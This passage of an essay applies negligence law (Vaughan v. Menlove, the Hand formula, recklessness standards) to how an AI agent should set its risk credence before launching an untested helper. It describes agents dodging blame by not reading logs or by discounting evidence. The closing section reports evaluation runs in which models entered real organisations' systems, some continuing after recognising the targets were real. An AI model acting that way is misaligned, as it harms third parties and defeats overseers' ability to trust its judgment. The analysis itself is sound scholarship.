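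The result does not depend on the details of this log, because the expected blame of not looking can never exceed the agent's initial credence in the bad outcome. An agent whose credence starts below 0.05 may therefore refuse any evidence. The defender could instead judge the agent as though it had read the log, but that means using the credence it should have had rather than the one it had.

A charge works better than a limit here too. If the agent were charged 20 times the expected blame of not looking, it would lose 0.2 and gain only 0.1 by staying ignorant, so it would read the log. The charge uses only the agent's own credences, and it works for an agent that knows the log may matter. It fails if the agent is wrongly sure that the log is blank, because not looking then has an expected blame of zero. We can then object only by claiming that the agent should have expected more from the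 log. The tracing theorists faced a similar problem with John and the unread booklet.

The defender's other option is to add a duty to inquire. Holly Smith, who introduced the idea of a benighting act, argues that this is hard for moral theories that base duties on an agent's beliefs. Lee-Stronach's *Duty and Ignorance* explains Smith's argument with the example of a manager who must lay off either Max or Mina. It would be more just to dismiss the less productive one, but the manager has no idea who that is. She could find out by tomorrow, or dismiss Max today because he joined more recently.

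Smith first considers a freestanding duty, which tells the manager to gather information whatever she believes. Smith objects that such duties give bad or vague advice, or have no clear rationale. A derivative duty would tell the manager to investigate when she believes it would help her fulfil her other duties. But she can do her duty without investigating, by dismissing Max. If she does investigate, she acquires a new duty to dismiss whoever turns out to be less productive, which she can also fulfil. According to Smith, the manager gains nothing by investigating, because fulfilling a duty that one has created earns no extra moral credit. If it did, we would have to promise to look after our neighbours' children rather than their goldfish, simply because that promise is weightier.

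The limit on expected blame has much the same effect on the software agent. The agent complies if it launches without running the test at a credence of 0.02, and also if it reads a bad log and then runs the test. Since making the launch safer earns no credit under the limit, reading the log can only create a new obligation.

Lee-Stronach replies that Smith relies too much on outright beliefs. The manager may have no opinion about who is less productive but still have degrees of confidence, perhaps covering a range of values. Given those degrees of confidence, the investigation can be worthwhile because it may keep her from dismissing the wrong person. Swenson also defends subjective theories against Smith, although Lee-Stronach prefers the approach from decision theory.

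Lee-Stronach's reply seems right for an agent that cares about the outcome and has sensible expectations about the evidence. In the helper example, such an agent would see that reading the log halves the danger. But an agent that wrongly expected the log to be uninformative would, by its own beliefs, have no duty to read it. A defender who thinks it still has that duty must say what the agent should have expected, or adopt a rule such as "always read the logs of earlier runs". The rule may be good engineering, but it reflects the designers' view of what evidence the agent should seek.

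A duty to inquire also doesn't prohibit an agent from weighing the log selectively once it has read it. To forbid that, the defender needs a standard for weighing evidence fairly, and the reasonable-agent standard already uses the credence that fair weighing would produce. But if the reasonable-agent standard counts only the evidence the agent already has, an agent can still keep its expected blame low by not reading the log.

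## Why does negligence law judge people by a reasonable person's foresight?

The reasonable-agent standard adapts the reasonable-person rule from negligence law, which governs compensation for harm caused by carelessness. Law students usually trace this rule to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case in which the defendant asked the court to apply a subjective standard instead.

### The hayrick

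Menlove built a hayrick, a large stack of hay, near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire by itself. The condition of this hay led people to argue about the danger, and Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said that "he would chance it". He did make a chimney through the hay, but the rick caught fire, perhaps because of the chimney. The flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

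The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They added that prudence varies so much from person to person that nobody can say what ordinary prudence is.

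Chief Justice Tindal used the same variation against them, saying that if liability depended on each person's judgment, it would be as variable as "the length of the foot of each individual". Juries had long applied the prudent-man rule to people who borrow or look after other people's goods, and had managed well enough. The other judges agreed, and the court refused a new trial.

Tindal's argument is weaker than it sounds, because a rule can be clear even if it depends on a fact that differs from person to person, as foot length does. The real difficulty with Menlove's rule is that a court cannot measure someone's judgment the way it could measure a foot.

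The case is also a poor test of the rule, because Menlove might well have lost under the standard he asked for. He knew that other people thought the rick was dangerous, and his remark about chancing it suggests that he saw some risk himself. One of the judges thought he was counting on his insurance. He is more like a software agent that starts to read a warning and stops than one that weighs the release notes honestly and gets them wrong. The court's rule covers both agents, but a subjective standard would excuse only the second.

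### Holmes's reasons

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, gave a fuller defence of the rule against two other theories in Lecture III of *The Common Law* (1881). One, which he attributes to the legal philosopher John Austin, treats negligence as a state of mind. On that theory, a man who carefully considered what a prudent person would do but got it wrong would not be negligent. Holmes replies that a court would tell the jury to decide whether the man's conduct was prudent, not whether he thought it was.

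Holmes also rejects the other theory, which makes people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. He cites *Brown v. Kendall*, a Massachusetts case about a man who raised a stick to separate two fighting dogs and accidentally hit someone in the eye. The court held that he was not liable unless he had failed to take ordinary care. Judging people by a reasonable person's foresight therefore also protects those who were careful.

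Holmes also sets aside the outcome when he looks for the basis of liability, even though nobody can sue until some harm has happened. In this respect, negligence law is ex ante, like expected blame.

Holmes gives three groups of reasons for preferring an external standard. The first is a practical problem of proof. Courts cannot precisely measure a person's powers and limitations, so they cannot adjust the standard to fit them. This reason would no longer apply if someone found a good way to measure what people are capable of. Holmes finds the other reasons more satisfactory.

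Holmes next considers the people who suffer the harm. A man who is born hasty and awkward may be forgiven in "the courts of Heaven", but his accidents are just as troublesome to his neighbours as deliberate carelessness. This argument alone would also justify holding people liable for accidents that nobody could have foreseen, since those are just as troublesome. Holmes avoids that conclusion by arguing separately that people have to act, and the public generally benefits when they do, so the law should not make them pay for harm that a prudent person could not have foreseen.

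The remaining reason is that people need to know what to expect of each other. Holmes writes that life in society requires "a certain average of conduct", so individuals must give up some of their peculiarities. Someone who lives next to a hayrick can't find out how intelligent its owner is, but can expect him to stack hay as carefully as other people do. For the same reason, Holmes thinks everyone should be held to the same standard and be able to find out what it is.

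He expects courts to replace the general test with specific rules as they gain experience. One of his examples is King Alfred's law about a man who runs onto a spear someone else is carrying. The carrier was liable if the point was three fingers higher than the back of the shaft, but not if the two were level. A carrier could check this without estimating a probability.

### The Hand formula

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the prudent person's choice as arithmetic. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, and five other barges lay outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines badly, and all six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the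 leak, because the man in charge of her had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

The court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless, because in that case her owner would have to bear part of the loss. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

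B < P × L

Hand gave none of these a number. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that the burden matters too, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

Suppose the stop test has a burden of 1 and a helper that ignores the stop command causes a loss of 20. If we use the agent's own credence of 0.02 that the helper will ignore the command, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. This is less than the burden, so the agent may skip the test. If we use the credence of 0.20 that a careful reader of the release notes would have, the expected loss is 4, so skipping the test is negligent.

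Strictly, the formula should use the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, since a tested helper still has a 0.01 chance of ignoring the command. The two figures then become 0.2 and 3.8, and the verdicts stay the same. This reduction in probability is also δ in the blameworthiness formula, so Hand's rule requires the test whenever

δ > B / L

With these numbers, B / L is 1/20, or 0.05, which is the limit on expected blame in the helper example. If we ignore the small adjustment for cost, a fixed limit is therefore equivalent to Hand's formula with one ratio of burden to loss. Designers can use that ratio to set the limit, but the limit will be wrong for cases where the ratio is different. If the helper could cause a loss of 200, the limit should be 0.005, and even an agent with a credence of 0.02 would have to run the test.

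Someone still has to supply the formula's P. Hand asked what was within "reasonable expectation" in a busy wartime harbour, not what the barge's owner had expected. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law, takes the same approach. Its negligence section, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. Foreseeability also matters in other kinds of liability, and *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) argues that some harms caused by AI are not foreseeable in the legal sense.

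Open Casebook's *Introduction to Negligence* describes cost-benefit analysis as an influential but "always controversial" test of reasonable behaviour. One reason to doubt the test is that it weighs a burden on one person against harm to another as if the same person bore both. Even someone who rejects the test must estimate the risk before deciding whether a precaution was worth taking.

### How far the standard bends

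The law adjusts the reasonable person to fit some defendants. Holmes explains that a blind man does not have to take precautions that require sight, but he must take his blindness into account when deciding what to do. The third Restatement likewise compares a person with a physical disability to a reasonably careful person with the same disability. It compares children to careful children of the same age, intelligence and experience, unless they are doing something dangerous that normally only adults do, such as driving.

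Adults with mental disabilities get much less allowance. Holmes thought pronounced insanity should excuse someone who plainly could not meet the standard. The third Restatement instead disregards an adult's mental disability when judging negligence. Problems of proof may explain why courts ignore small differences in intelligence, but they cannot justify ignoring a severe and well-documented illness. A better justification is that the victim suffers the same harm either way. Critics can fairly ask why that argument does not apply equally to blindness.

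Courts judge professionals partly by the practice of their profession. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, contrast medical malpractice, where established practice carries great weight, with ordinary negligence, where custom is only evidence. Their main example of ordinary negligence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions. Tugboats without radio receivers had missed storm warnings. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand held the owners negligent because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices. The law can therefore expect a reasonable person to take precautions that most of the trade does not.

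People who know more than most must use what they know. *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* sets out a rule that counts unusual skills or knowledge among the circumstances that determine whether someone was reasonably careful. Suppose the release notes contain no warning and most agents would reasonably give a fault a probability of 0.02. If our software agent had seen this helper ignore a stop command on an earlier job, it could not rely on that figure. It would have to act on the probability a careful agent would reach after seeing the same thing.

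This rule concerns what a person knows, not how worried the person is. An agent that gave a fault a probability of 0.40 for no good reason would have a bad estimate, not superior knowledge. Negligence law thus starts with the information the defendant had and adds things that everyone should know, but asks what a reasonable person would have concluded from them. Tindal relied on such common knowledge when he said it is "well known" that carelessly stacked hay can catch fire.

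### What the defendant was aware of

Criminal law more often requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have followed, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". He is negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk. In both cases, his conduct must also be a gross deviation from what the law expects of someone in his situation, given the circumstances known to him.

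States use very similar wording. Under the definition published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2025), a reckless person "is aware of and consciously disregards" the risk. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* describes negligence as inadvertently creating a risk.

In *Beyond Belief* (2006), Johnson restates the definitions of negligence and recklessness in terms of probability. Negligence depends on how likely the harm would have seemed to a reasonable person who knew exactly what the defendant knew. Recklessness also requires that the harm seemed likely enough to the defendant himself.

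Johnson uses this approach to criticise a ruling about Christopher Wilson, who shot a friend while they were discussing which of them should inject heroin first. Wilson admitted pulling the trigger but testified that he believed the gun was unloaded. A federal court held that such a belief, if reasonable, would rule out recklessness. Johnson disagrees, because someone can reasonably believe a gun is unloaded and still think there is a one-in-ten chance it is loaded.

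To show why this matters, he gives a harmless joke a value of 1 and the friend's death a value of −100. Pulling the trigger then has an expected value of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1

while not pulling it has a value of about zero. For the joke to be worth the risk, the probability that the gun was unloaded would have to be at least 0.99. Johnson also cites the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who thought it would be culpable to pick one of a thousand guns and fire it at someone, knowing that one was loaded.

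The same approach separates negligence from recklessness in the helper example. The table uses an assumed burden of 1 for the test and leaves out the small risk that remains after testing, so the highest acceptable probability is 1 divided by the loss.

| Loss if the helper ignores the command | Highest acceptable probability | Agent's own credence | Reasonable credence | Launching untested is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
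| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Negligent |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Reckless |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | Neither |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Reckless |

The fourth row follows Johnson's view that recklessness requires everything negligence requires, plus awareness, so a needlessly anxious agent that takes a small risk is not reckless. The last row shows that a test of awareness need not be lenient, because a credence of 0.02 is enough when the loss is large. A criminal court would also have to find a substantial risk and a gross departure from the standard.

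Many American courts make an exception for drunkenness. They treat someone as reckless if he chose to get drunk and so missed a risk he would have seen sober. This rule gives one answer to the question Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner left open about their drunk driver, which is to replace his credence with the one he would have had sober.

### People who could not have done better

The most serious objection to the external standard is that some people cannot meet it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that before punishing someone for negligence, a court should ask whether he failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether he could have taken them given his own mental and physical capacities. Hart thought it could be fair to punish people who failed to think when they were able to, but not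 people who lacked the ability.

The capacity view of ignorance makes the same distinction. If Menlove was as slow-witted as his lawyers implied, a court that asked only Hart's first question would condemn him for something he could not help. Criminal law partly addresses this problem. Open Casebook notes that punishing people for what they should have been aware of creates "potential injustice", and that many jurisdictions therefore require a worse kind of negligence for a crime than for a tort. But this doesn't fully answer Hart, since a person may fall far below the standard because he is unable to meet it.

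Defenders of the tort rule reply that tort allocates losses and does not measure what people deserve. Once the cottages have burned down, either Vaughan or Menlove has to bear the loss, and making Menlove pay does not imply that he is wicked. This is a good answer to the charge that the law insults people of limited ability, but a weaker defence of Holmes. He objects to making careful people pay for accidents because they had no power to avoid what they could not foresee. A man incapable of ordinary foresight lacks that power too, so Holmes has to appeal to the neighbours' interests to justify treating him differently.

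The reply also limits what we can infer about blame from negligence law. If the external standard is a way of allocating losses, its long use in tort shows only that a legal system may have good reasons to act on the figure of 0.20, not that an agent with an honest credence of 0.02 deserves blame for the launch.

### Using the standard before acting

Courts apply the standard after something has gone wrong, but an AI that limits its expected blame has to apply it before it acts. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard* argues that American criminal law confuses the question of which risks the law forbids with the question of whether a person who ignored a forbidden risk is culpable enough to be convicted. A rule that guides an agent in advance mainly has to answer the first question, which affects how much of Holmes's case applies to an AI.

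His argument from proof only partly applies. An agent deciding whether to run a test does not have to prove its credence to a jury. But the designers who set its limit need to know that credence, and current methods may misread it by enough to change the verdict. The reasonable credence may also be hard to establish, so difficulty of proof does not clearly favour either standard.

The argument from the victim's point of view is stronger before the act, when the agent can still prevent the harm. A helper that ignores its operators is just as dangerous if the agent that launched it was honestly mistaken. The agent therefore has a reason to use the most accurate probability its evidence can support. It can't use facts that nobody could have discovered, so the argument does not lead to strict liability here.

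The need for a common level of care depends on how many agents there are and who relies on them. Operators who run many copies of the software agent need all the copies to take similar precautions, even if the copies reason their way to different credences. Operators of a single, closely supervised agent have less reason to insist on uniformity.

Applying this standard before any harm occurs also raises a difficulty that Holmes did not have to face. His careful but mistaken defendant had already asked himself what a prudent man would do. Telling him to ask again would not have helped, and a jury could correct his answer only after the harm. An agent told to use a reasonable credence may be in the same position, since it may already think that 0.02 is reasonable. A specific rule such as "run the stop test before every launch" avoids this problem, because an agent can follow it without knowing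 that its estimate is wrong. But the rule would also make the agent test helpers that are almost certainly safe. To avoid those unnecessary tests without trusting the agent's first estimate, the system needs a way to work out, before the launch, what a reasonable agent would believe.

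## What would a reasonable agent believe on an AI's evidence?

The reasonable agent is hypothetical, so anyone who builds the standard into an AI has to decide how competent that agent is, what evidence it has, and whether the evidence supports a single credence or a range. In the helper example, we set the reasonable credence at 0.20 without making any of these decisions. Each one could move that credence below 0.06, where the software agent may skip the stop test.

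### How competent is the reasonable agent?

Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI researchers should make the legal standard an explicit goal. Models increasingly work in areas where human behaviour has set the norm, and the law already uses this standard to govern that behaviour. Nobody can define the standard exactly, but people mostly manage to follow it, since few disputes reach a court. Rane also thinks researchers should care about what kind of mistakes a model makes, not only how many, because people can understand a reasonable mistake and limit the damage.

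This is a good argument for having the standard, but it doesn't establish how competent the reasonable agent must be. Several candidates remain even after Rane rules out the average person, who may occasionally text while driving.

Suppose the release notes mention that the helper finishes writing any open file before it responds to other commands. Someone who has never managed software would see no warning in this and might keep their estimate at 0.02. An engineer would realise that a write that never finishes could block the stop command. Our figure of 0.20 assumed a reader like the engineer. If we used an ordinary person instead, the reasonable-agent standard would permit the untested launch, as the subjective standard does. The engineer seems the better comparison, because the agent is doing an engineer's job and courts judge professionals partly by the practice of their profession.

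A designer could instead compare the agent with other AIs. In *How to make a reasonable person*, experiment participants constructed a reasonable person by starting from the defendant and keeping the defendant's normal attributes. This method could lower the standard for an AI. If language models normally miss warnings buried in long documents, a reasonable model would miss them too.

The best available AI is a higher standard, but it changes with every new release, so an unchanged agent could meet it in spring and fail it in autumn. A small model may also be unable to meet it, and Hart objected to judging people by abilities they lack. His objection matters less here, because designers can let the small model consult a better one. It makes sense to require as much competence as the whole system can bring to the decision with a burden that is small compared with the risk.

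### Standards that do not produce a credence

Several recent proposals for a reasonable AI do not supply a probability for the blameworthiness formula, because their purpose is to decide who should pay after an accident.

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that ordinary people's performance is too low a standard for AI, which can and should outperform them on many tasks. There are often too few other AIs to provide a baseline. He therefore considers an algorithm negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined group of humans and AIs who engage in the same type of conduct.

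For example, suppose people launch 9,000 helpers with 90 accidents, and AI agents launch 1,000 with 5 accidents. The combined rate is 95 in 10,000, or 0.95%, so an agent with a rate of 0.8% passes. If AI agents later launch 9,000 and people launch 1,000, at the same accident rates as before, the combined rate drops to 0.55% and the same agent fails. Diamantis wants the standard to become stricter in this way as algorithms improve and spread.

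But an accident rate covers many launches, and the software agent has to decide about one helper. The combined rate doesn't reflect this helper's release notes. An agent could also keep its rate low by launching mostly harmless helpers while being reckless with the few dangerous ones.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that, despite its name, sets out developers' duties to others. They would have to build agents that check the limits of their task, are open about the information they have, confirm steps with the user as they go, and keep detailed logs. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao would have a court use the log to find where the agent went beyond the task it was permitted to do. He rejects examining the model's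 internals to find what it "decided", because interpretability research is not yet reliable enough to serve as evidence.

An agent built this way would ask before making a large payment, whatever it believed about the user's wishes. The software agent could also ask its operators before every untested launch. This rule is workable, but it replaces expected blame rather than helping to calculate it.

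*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) also considers a developer whose autonomous agent injures someone and who argues that nobody could have foreseen the exact chain of events. Abungu replies that the agent's opacity results from the developer's own choices, such as preferring performance to interpretability. When American courts decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, he wants them to ask whether the broad category of harm was foreseeable. It is foreseeable, for instance, that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.

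This suits a developer who releases thousands of agents, but the category is too broad for a single launch. If each of 100 helpers independently has a 0.02 chance of ignoring a stop command, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The agent needs the probability for the one helper it is considering launching. Abungu's argument from fairness also doesn't apply to the agent, because the agent did not choose its own opacity.

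### What counts as the AI's evidence?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, come closer to what the formula needs. They want the companies behind AI agents to keep records from which one can calculate each party's responsibility for a harm. Part of that calculation is the party's epistemic position at a given time, which they define as a pair:

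- the information available to the party, or that one could reasonably expect to be available to it;
- the harms it could reasonably have foreseen on that information, judged by what a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated.

Hu and colleagues chose an objective definition so that parties cannot escape responsibility by deliberately keeping themselves ignorant, for instance through poor documentation. If the harm was foreseeable, a party's responsibility is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of that harm. Otherwise, its responsibility is zero.

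The definition assumes human parties but would also fit an AI. However, it only classifies a harm as foreseeable or not, so a helper ignoring a stop command counts as a foreseeable harm at a credence of 0.02 and also at 0.20. Separating the two cases would require a threshold, such as counting only harms with a probability above 0.05, and applying that threshold would require knowing the probability.

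The definition also leaves open what information one could reasonably expect to be available. For the software agent, the narrowest answer is whatever is in its context, including the release notes, which are enough to give 0.20. But under this answer, the agent could avoid evidence by not opening files.

A broader answer also counts whatever a single lookup would show, such as the unread log of the helper's earlier runs. A careful reader of the notes would assign a 0.2 chance that the log shows trouble, which would raise their credence to 0.84, and a 0.8 chance that it is clean, which would lower it to 0.04. If the log is clean, expected blame is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 and the agent may launch without testing. If it shows trouble, expected blame is 0.83. Counting more evidence can therefore relax the standard as well as tighten it.

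A court can open the log after an accident and use what it finds, but the agent has to read the log before the launch to use its contents. For the agent, this version of the standard therefore amounts to an instruction to read the log. Designers would have to decide which lookups to include. The stop test also provides information, and if it counted as a lookup, the standard would require it every time. The natural way to separate reading from testing is by effort, but the test in our example also takes little effort, so any line between them will be somewhat arbitrary.

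The broadest answer counts everything in the model's training data as its evidence. But a model that trained on a forum thread describing exactly this helper's fault does not have the thread available the way it has text in its context. It may have retained nothing from the thread, or may recall it only when a question uses the right words. If all of that text counted, the agent "should have known" about almost any danger described online, which comes close to strict liability.

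A more practical test is whether the agent recalls the information when asked directly. Before the launch, the system could prompt the agent for what it knows about the helper and add the answer to the agent's context. But we can expect any competent agent to have general background knowledge, just as Chief Justice Tindal expected everyone to know that badly stacked hay can catch fire.

### One credence or a range?

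Two careful engineers might read the same notes and log and still disagree, one estimating the risk at 0.04 and the other at 0.30. Philosophers who defend uniqueness hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence, so at least one engineer has made a mistake. Permissivists hold that both may be reasonable, for example because they started from different but equally sensible assumptions.

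The law sometimes accepts that two readings are equally reasonable. Rane describes *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), which concerned a contract for cotton to arrive on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and each party said it had meant a different one. The court refused to enforce the contract. The software agent doesn't have that option, because it has to launch with a test, launch without one, or not launch at all.

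With a range from 0.04 to 0.30, the expected blame of skipping the test runs from 0.03 to 0.29, so the limit of 0.05 lies inside it. If the test misses half of all faults at every credence, the range is 0.02 to 0.15 and the problem remains. The designers need a further rule:

| Rule | Credence used | Expected blame | May the agent launch untested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest reasonable credence | 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes |
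| Use the agent's own credence of 0.02, moved to the nearest reasonable value | 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Use the average of the two ends | 0.17 | 0.16 | No |
| Use the highest reasonable credence | 0.30 | 0.29 | No |

The lenient rules make sense for a court, because it is hard to condemn someone for acting on a risk estimate of 0.04 if a reasonable person could have reached it. That reason doesn't apply to an agent deciding whether to run a short test. Under either lenient rule, the agent could overlook the warning entirely and still launch.

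Using the highest credence goes too far in the other direction. One pessimistic reader would be enough to require a test, and consulting more people can only widen the range. An average avoids both problems and gives the agent a single number for the expected loss, but its quality depends on whose estimates go into it.

### Can models predict what people find reasonable?

Designers might want to consult a model instead of people, because asking people about every launch would be slow and expensive. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tests whether models share ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable. He treated each session with a model as a separate participant, since no session retained anything from another. In most sessions in his main analyses, the model played an assigned character, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education. He randomly assigned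 sessions to different versions of a story and checked whether the models' answers changed in the same direction as people's had.

One of Arbel's three replications is of an experiment in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger 2021) on how lay people judge negligence. Participants read accident stories in which someone had failed to take a precaution. The stories varied in how many people usually took the precaution (10% or 90%) and in whether it was worth its cost. Arbel ran seven models with 99 characters and four stories each, once in character and once without, for 5,544 planned responses. The table gives the change in negligence ratings on a 21-point scale.

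| Change in the story | People | Models in character |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | +1.11 | +4.41 |

Common practice influenced both people and models more than cost did, although textbooks on negligence teach the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the seven models that didn't show this order. But the models reacted about twice as strongly as people to common practice and about four times as strongly to cost. The effect of cost on people was small enough to be due to chance. Playing a character brought the models closer to people on cost but took them slightly further away on common practice.

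The other replications had similar results. In one, a shop clerk lies to a customer who wants to earn reward points and does not care what he buys. People thought a lie about the points mattered more to him than a lie about what the product was, yet they thought he had consented more when the lie was about the points. Seven of eight models reproduced each half of this odd pattern, although they rated consent much lower overall than people did. In the other, a fee is hidden in a contract's small print. People thought a court was more likely to enforce the fee than the customer was to have consented to it, and they rated its fairness lowest. All eight models did the same.

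Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than how much each one matters. This is a serious drawback for our purpose, because a limit of 0.05 depends on the size of the risk. His participants and models also judged conduct without estimating how likely an accident was. If agents rarely ran stop tests, a simulated juror who judged as they did would probably forgive the software agent for skipping one. Judge Hand would not, since he found tugboat owners negligent for lacking radios even though most of their trade lacked them too.

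Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. The models' answers usually fell within the range of the human ones but tended to favour governments and companies. The median person thought a criminal defendant could reasonably wait 6 weeks for trial, while the median model answer was 12 weeks. The median person thought a carmaker should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the median model answer was 5%.

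One question, about how likely a company found liable for pollution was to pollute again, comes close to asking for a credence. The median answer was 50% for people and 30% for models. Nobody knows the right answer, so we cannot tell who was more accurate, but a designer who used the models as a reference would have assumed a much lower risk. Patel and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning and gave them no documents. A model that had studied a helper's release notes might do better.

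### Computing a reference credence

The simplest way to get a reasonable credence is to give the agent's evidence to a second model and ask for a probability. A second model that gains nothing from a quick launch has no reason to weigh the evidence selectively. It can also be more capable than the agent. But it may miss the same warning as the agent for the same reason, especially if the two models come from the same developer or were trained on much of the same text.

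A panel of models helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of n models estimates the risk with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ten models have independent errors, the variance of their average is 0.10σ². If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.64σ², which is worse than the 0.50σ² from two independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it below 0.60σ². Averaging also does not reduce a bias that all the models share.

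We don't know how large ρ is for questions like the software agent's. Patel and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because the models agreed with one another more than people did on most questions. Nearly all of them gave landlords exactly 24 hours. On a few questions, including how long a government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the models differed more than people did. Similar answers also don't establish shared errors, since models might agree because they are right. Measuring shared errors would require questions with known answers.

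The third method is to calibrate a forecaster against records of what happened to earlier helpers. This can correct an error that all the models share, because the records don't depend on any model's estimates. The helper example suits this method unusually well, because past stop tests directly measure how often the test catches a fault. If 19 of 100 comparable helpers failed the test, a good first estimate of expected blame is 0.19.

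Such records have weaknesses too. If only 5 of the 100 had failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which again includes the limit. Someone has to decide which helpers are comparable, and a new kind of helper has no record. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If 10% of all helpers fail, a forecaster that answers 0.10 every time is right on average but cannot tell a dangerous helper from a safe one. If agents test only the helpers they consider risky, the records will exaggerate the danger of the others. Testing a random sample of helpers, however safe they look, would fix this last problem.

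### When the AI knows more than the reference agent

A reference credence can also be too low because the software agent knows something the reference agent doesn't. Suppose the agent saw this helper ignore a stop command yesterday and estimates the risk at 0.20, while a second model without this information estimates it at 0.02. Negligence law would hold the agent to what it knows, and Hu and colleagues similarly base responsibility on what a party "knew, or should reasonably have known".

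One remedy is to use the higher of the actual and the reasonable credence. An agent that overlooks a warning must then use the reasonable credence, and an agent with extra knowledge must use its own. In both cases, the credence is 0.20 and the agent must run the test.

The rule has to apply to expected blame, not to each probability separately. The agent in the earlier example wrongly believed that the test catches no faults, so it put the risk at 0.20 with or without a test. The reference figures are 0.20 without a test and 0.01 with one. If we take the higher probability in each case, expected blame is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and the agent may skip the test. If we calculate expected blame from each set of beliefs and then take the larger result, we get 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the agent must run the test.

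Even in this form, the rule can only make an agent more cautious. An agent that has checked the helper's code and correctly lowered its credence to 0.02 must still test if the reference is 0.20. An agent whose own credence is needlessly high must also test, though negligence law would not require it to. Random error adds further caution because the rule uses the higher credence. If both credences are estimates of a true risk of 0.05, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.02, the higher one will average about 0.061, just above the level at which the agent must test.

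When the agent knows more than the second model, the higher-of-two rule still depends on the agent's honesty. An agent that saw the helper fail yesterday could keep its expected blame low by discounting what it saw. Where possible, it is better to pass the observation to the second model, which can then estimate the risk from the same evidence. The rule would remain as a backstop for knowledge the agent cannot pass on, such as a vague memory from training.

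### What Anthropic's models believed about their targets

A real case in July 2026 depended on what AI systems believed about their situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, found in a review of 141,006 runs, in which its models entered the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network, and was told in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner.

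The three models involved all began by assuming that the real systems were part of the exercise, but they reacted differently to later evidence:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the organisations that had certified its connections, which were genuine, and because the systems showed a date in 2026. When automated scanners responded to what it had done, it took them for scripted parts of the test.
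- An internal research model realised late in its run that a system it had entered belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

To apply expected blame, we can treat the bad outcome as harm to an organisation that never agreed to take part. Stopping would have avoided any further harm, so the expected blame of continuing was roughly the probability that the target was real and its owner had not consented, assuming that continuing would harm such an owner. With a limit of 0.05, a 5% chance would have required the model to stop. Anthropic published no such probabilities, so these figures are only illustrative.

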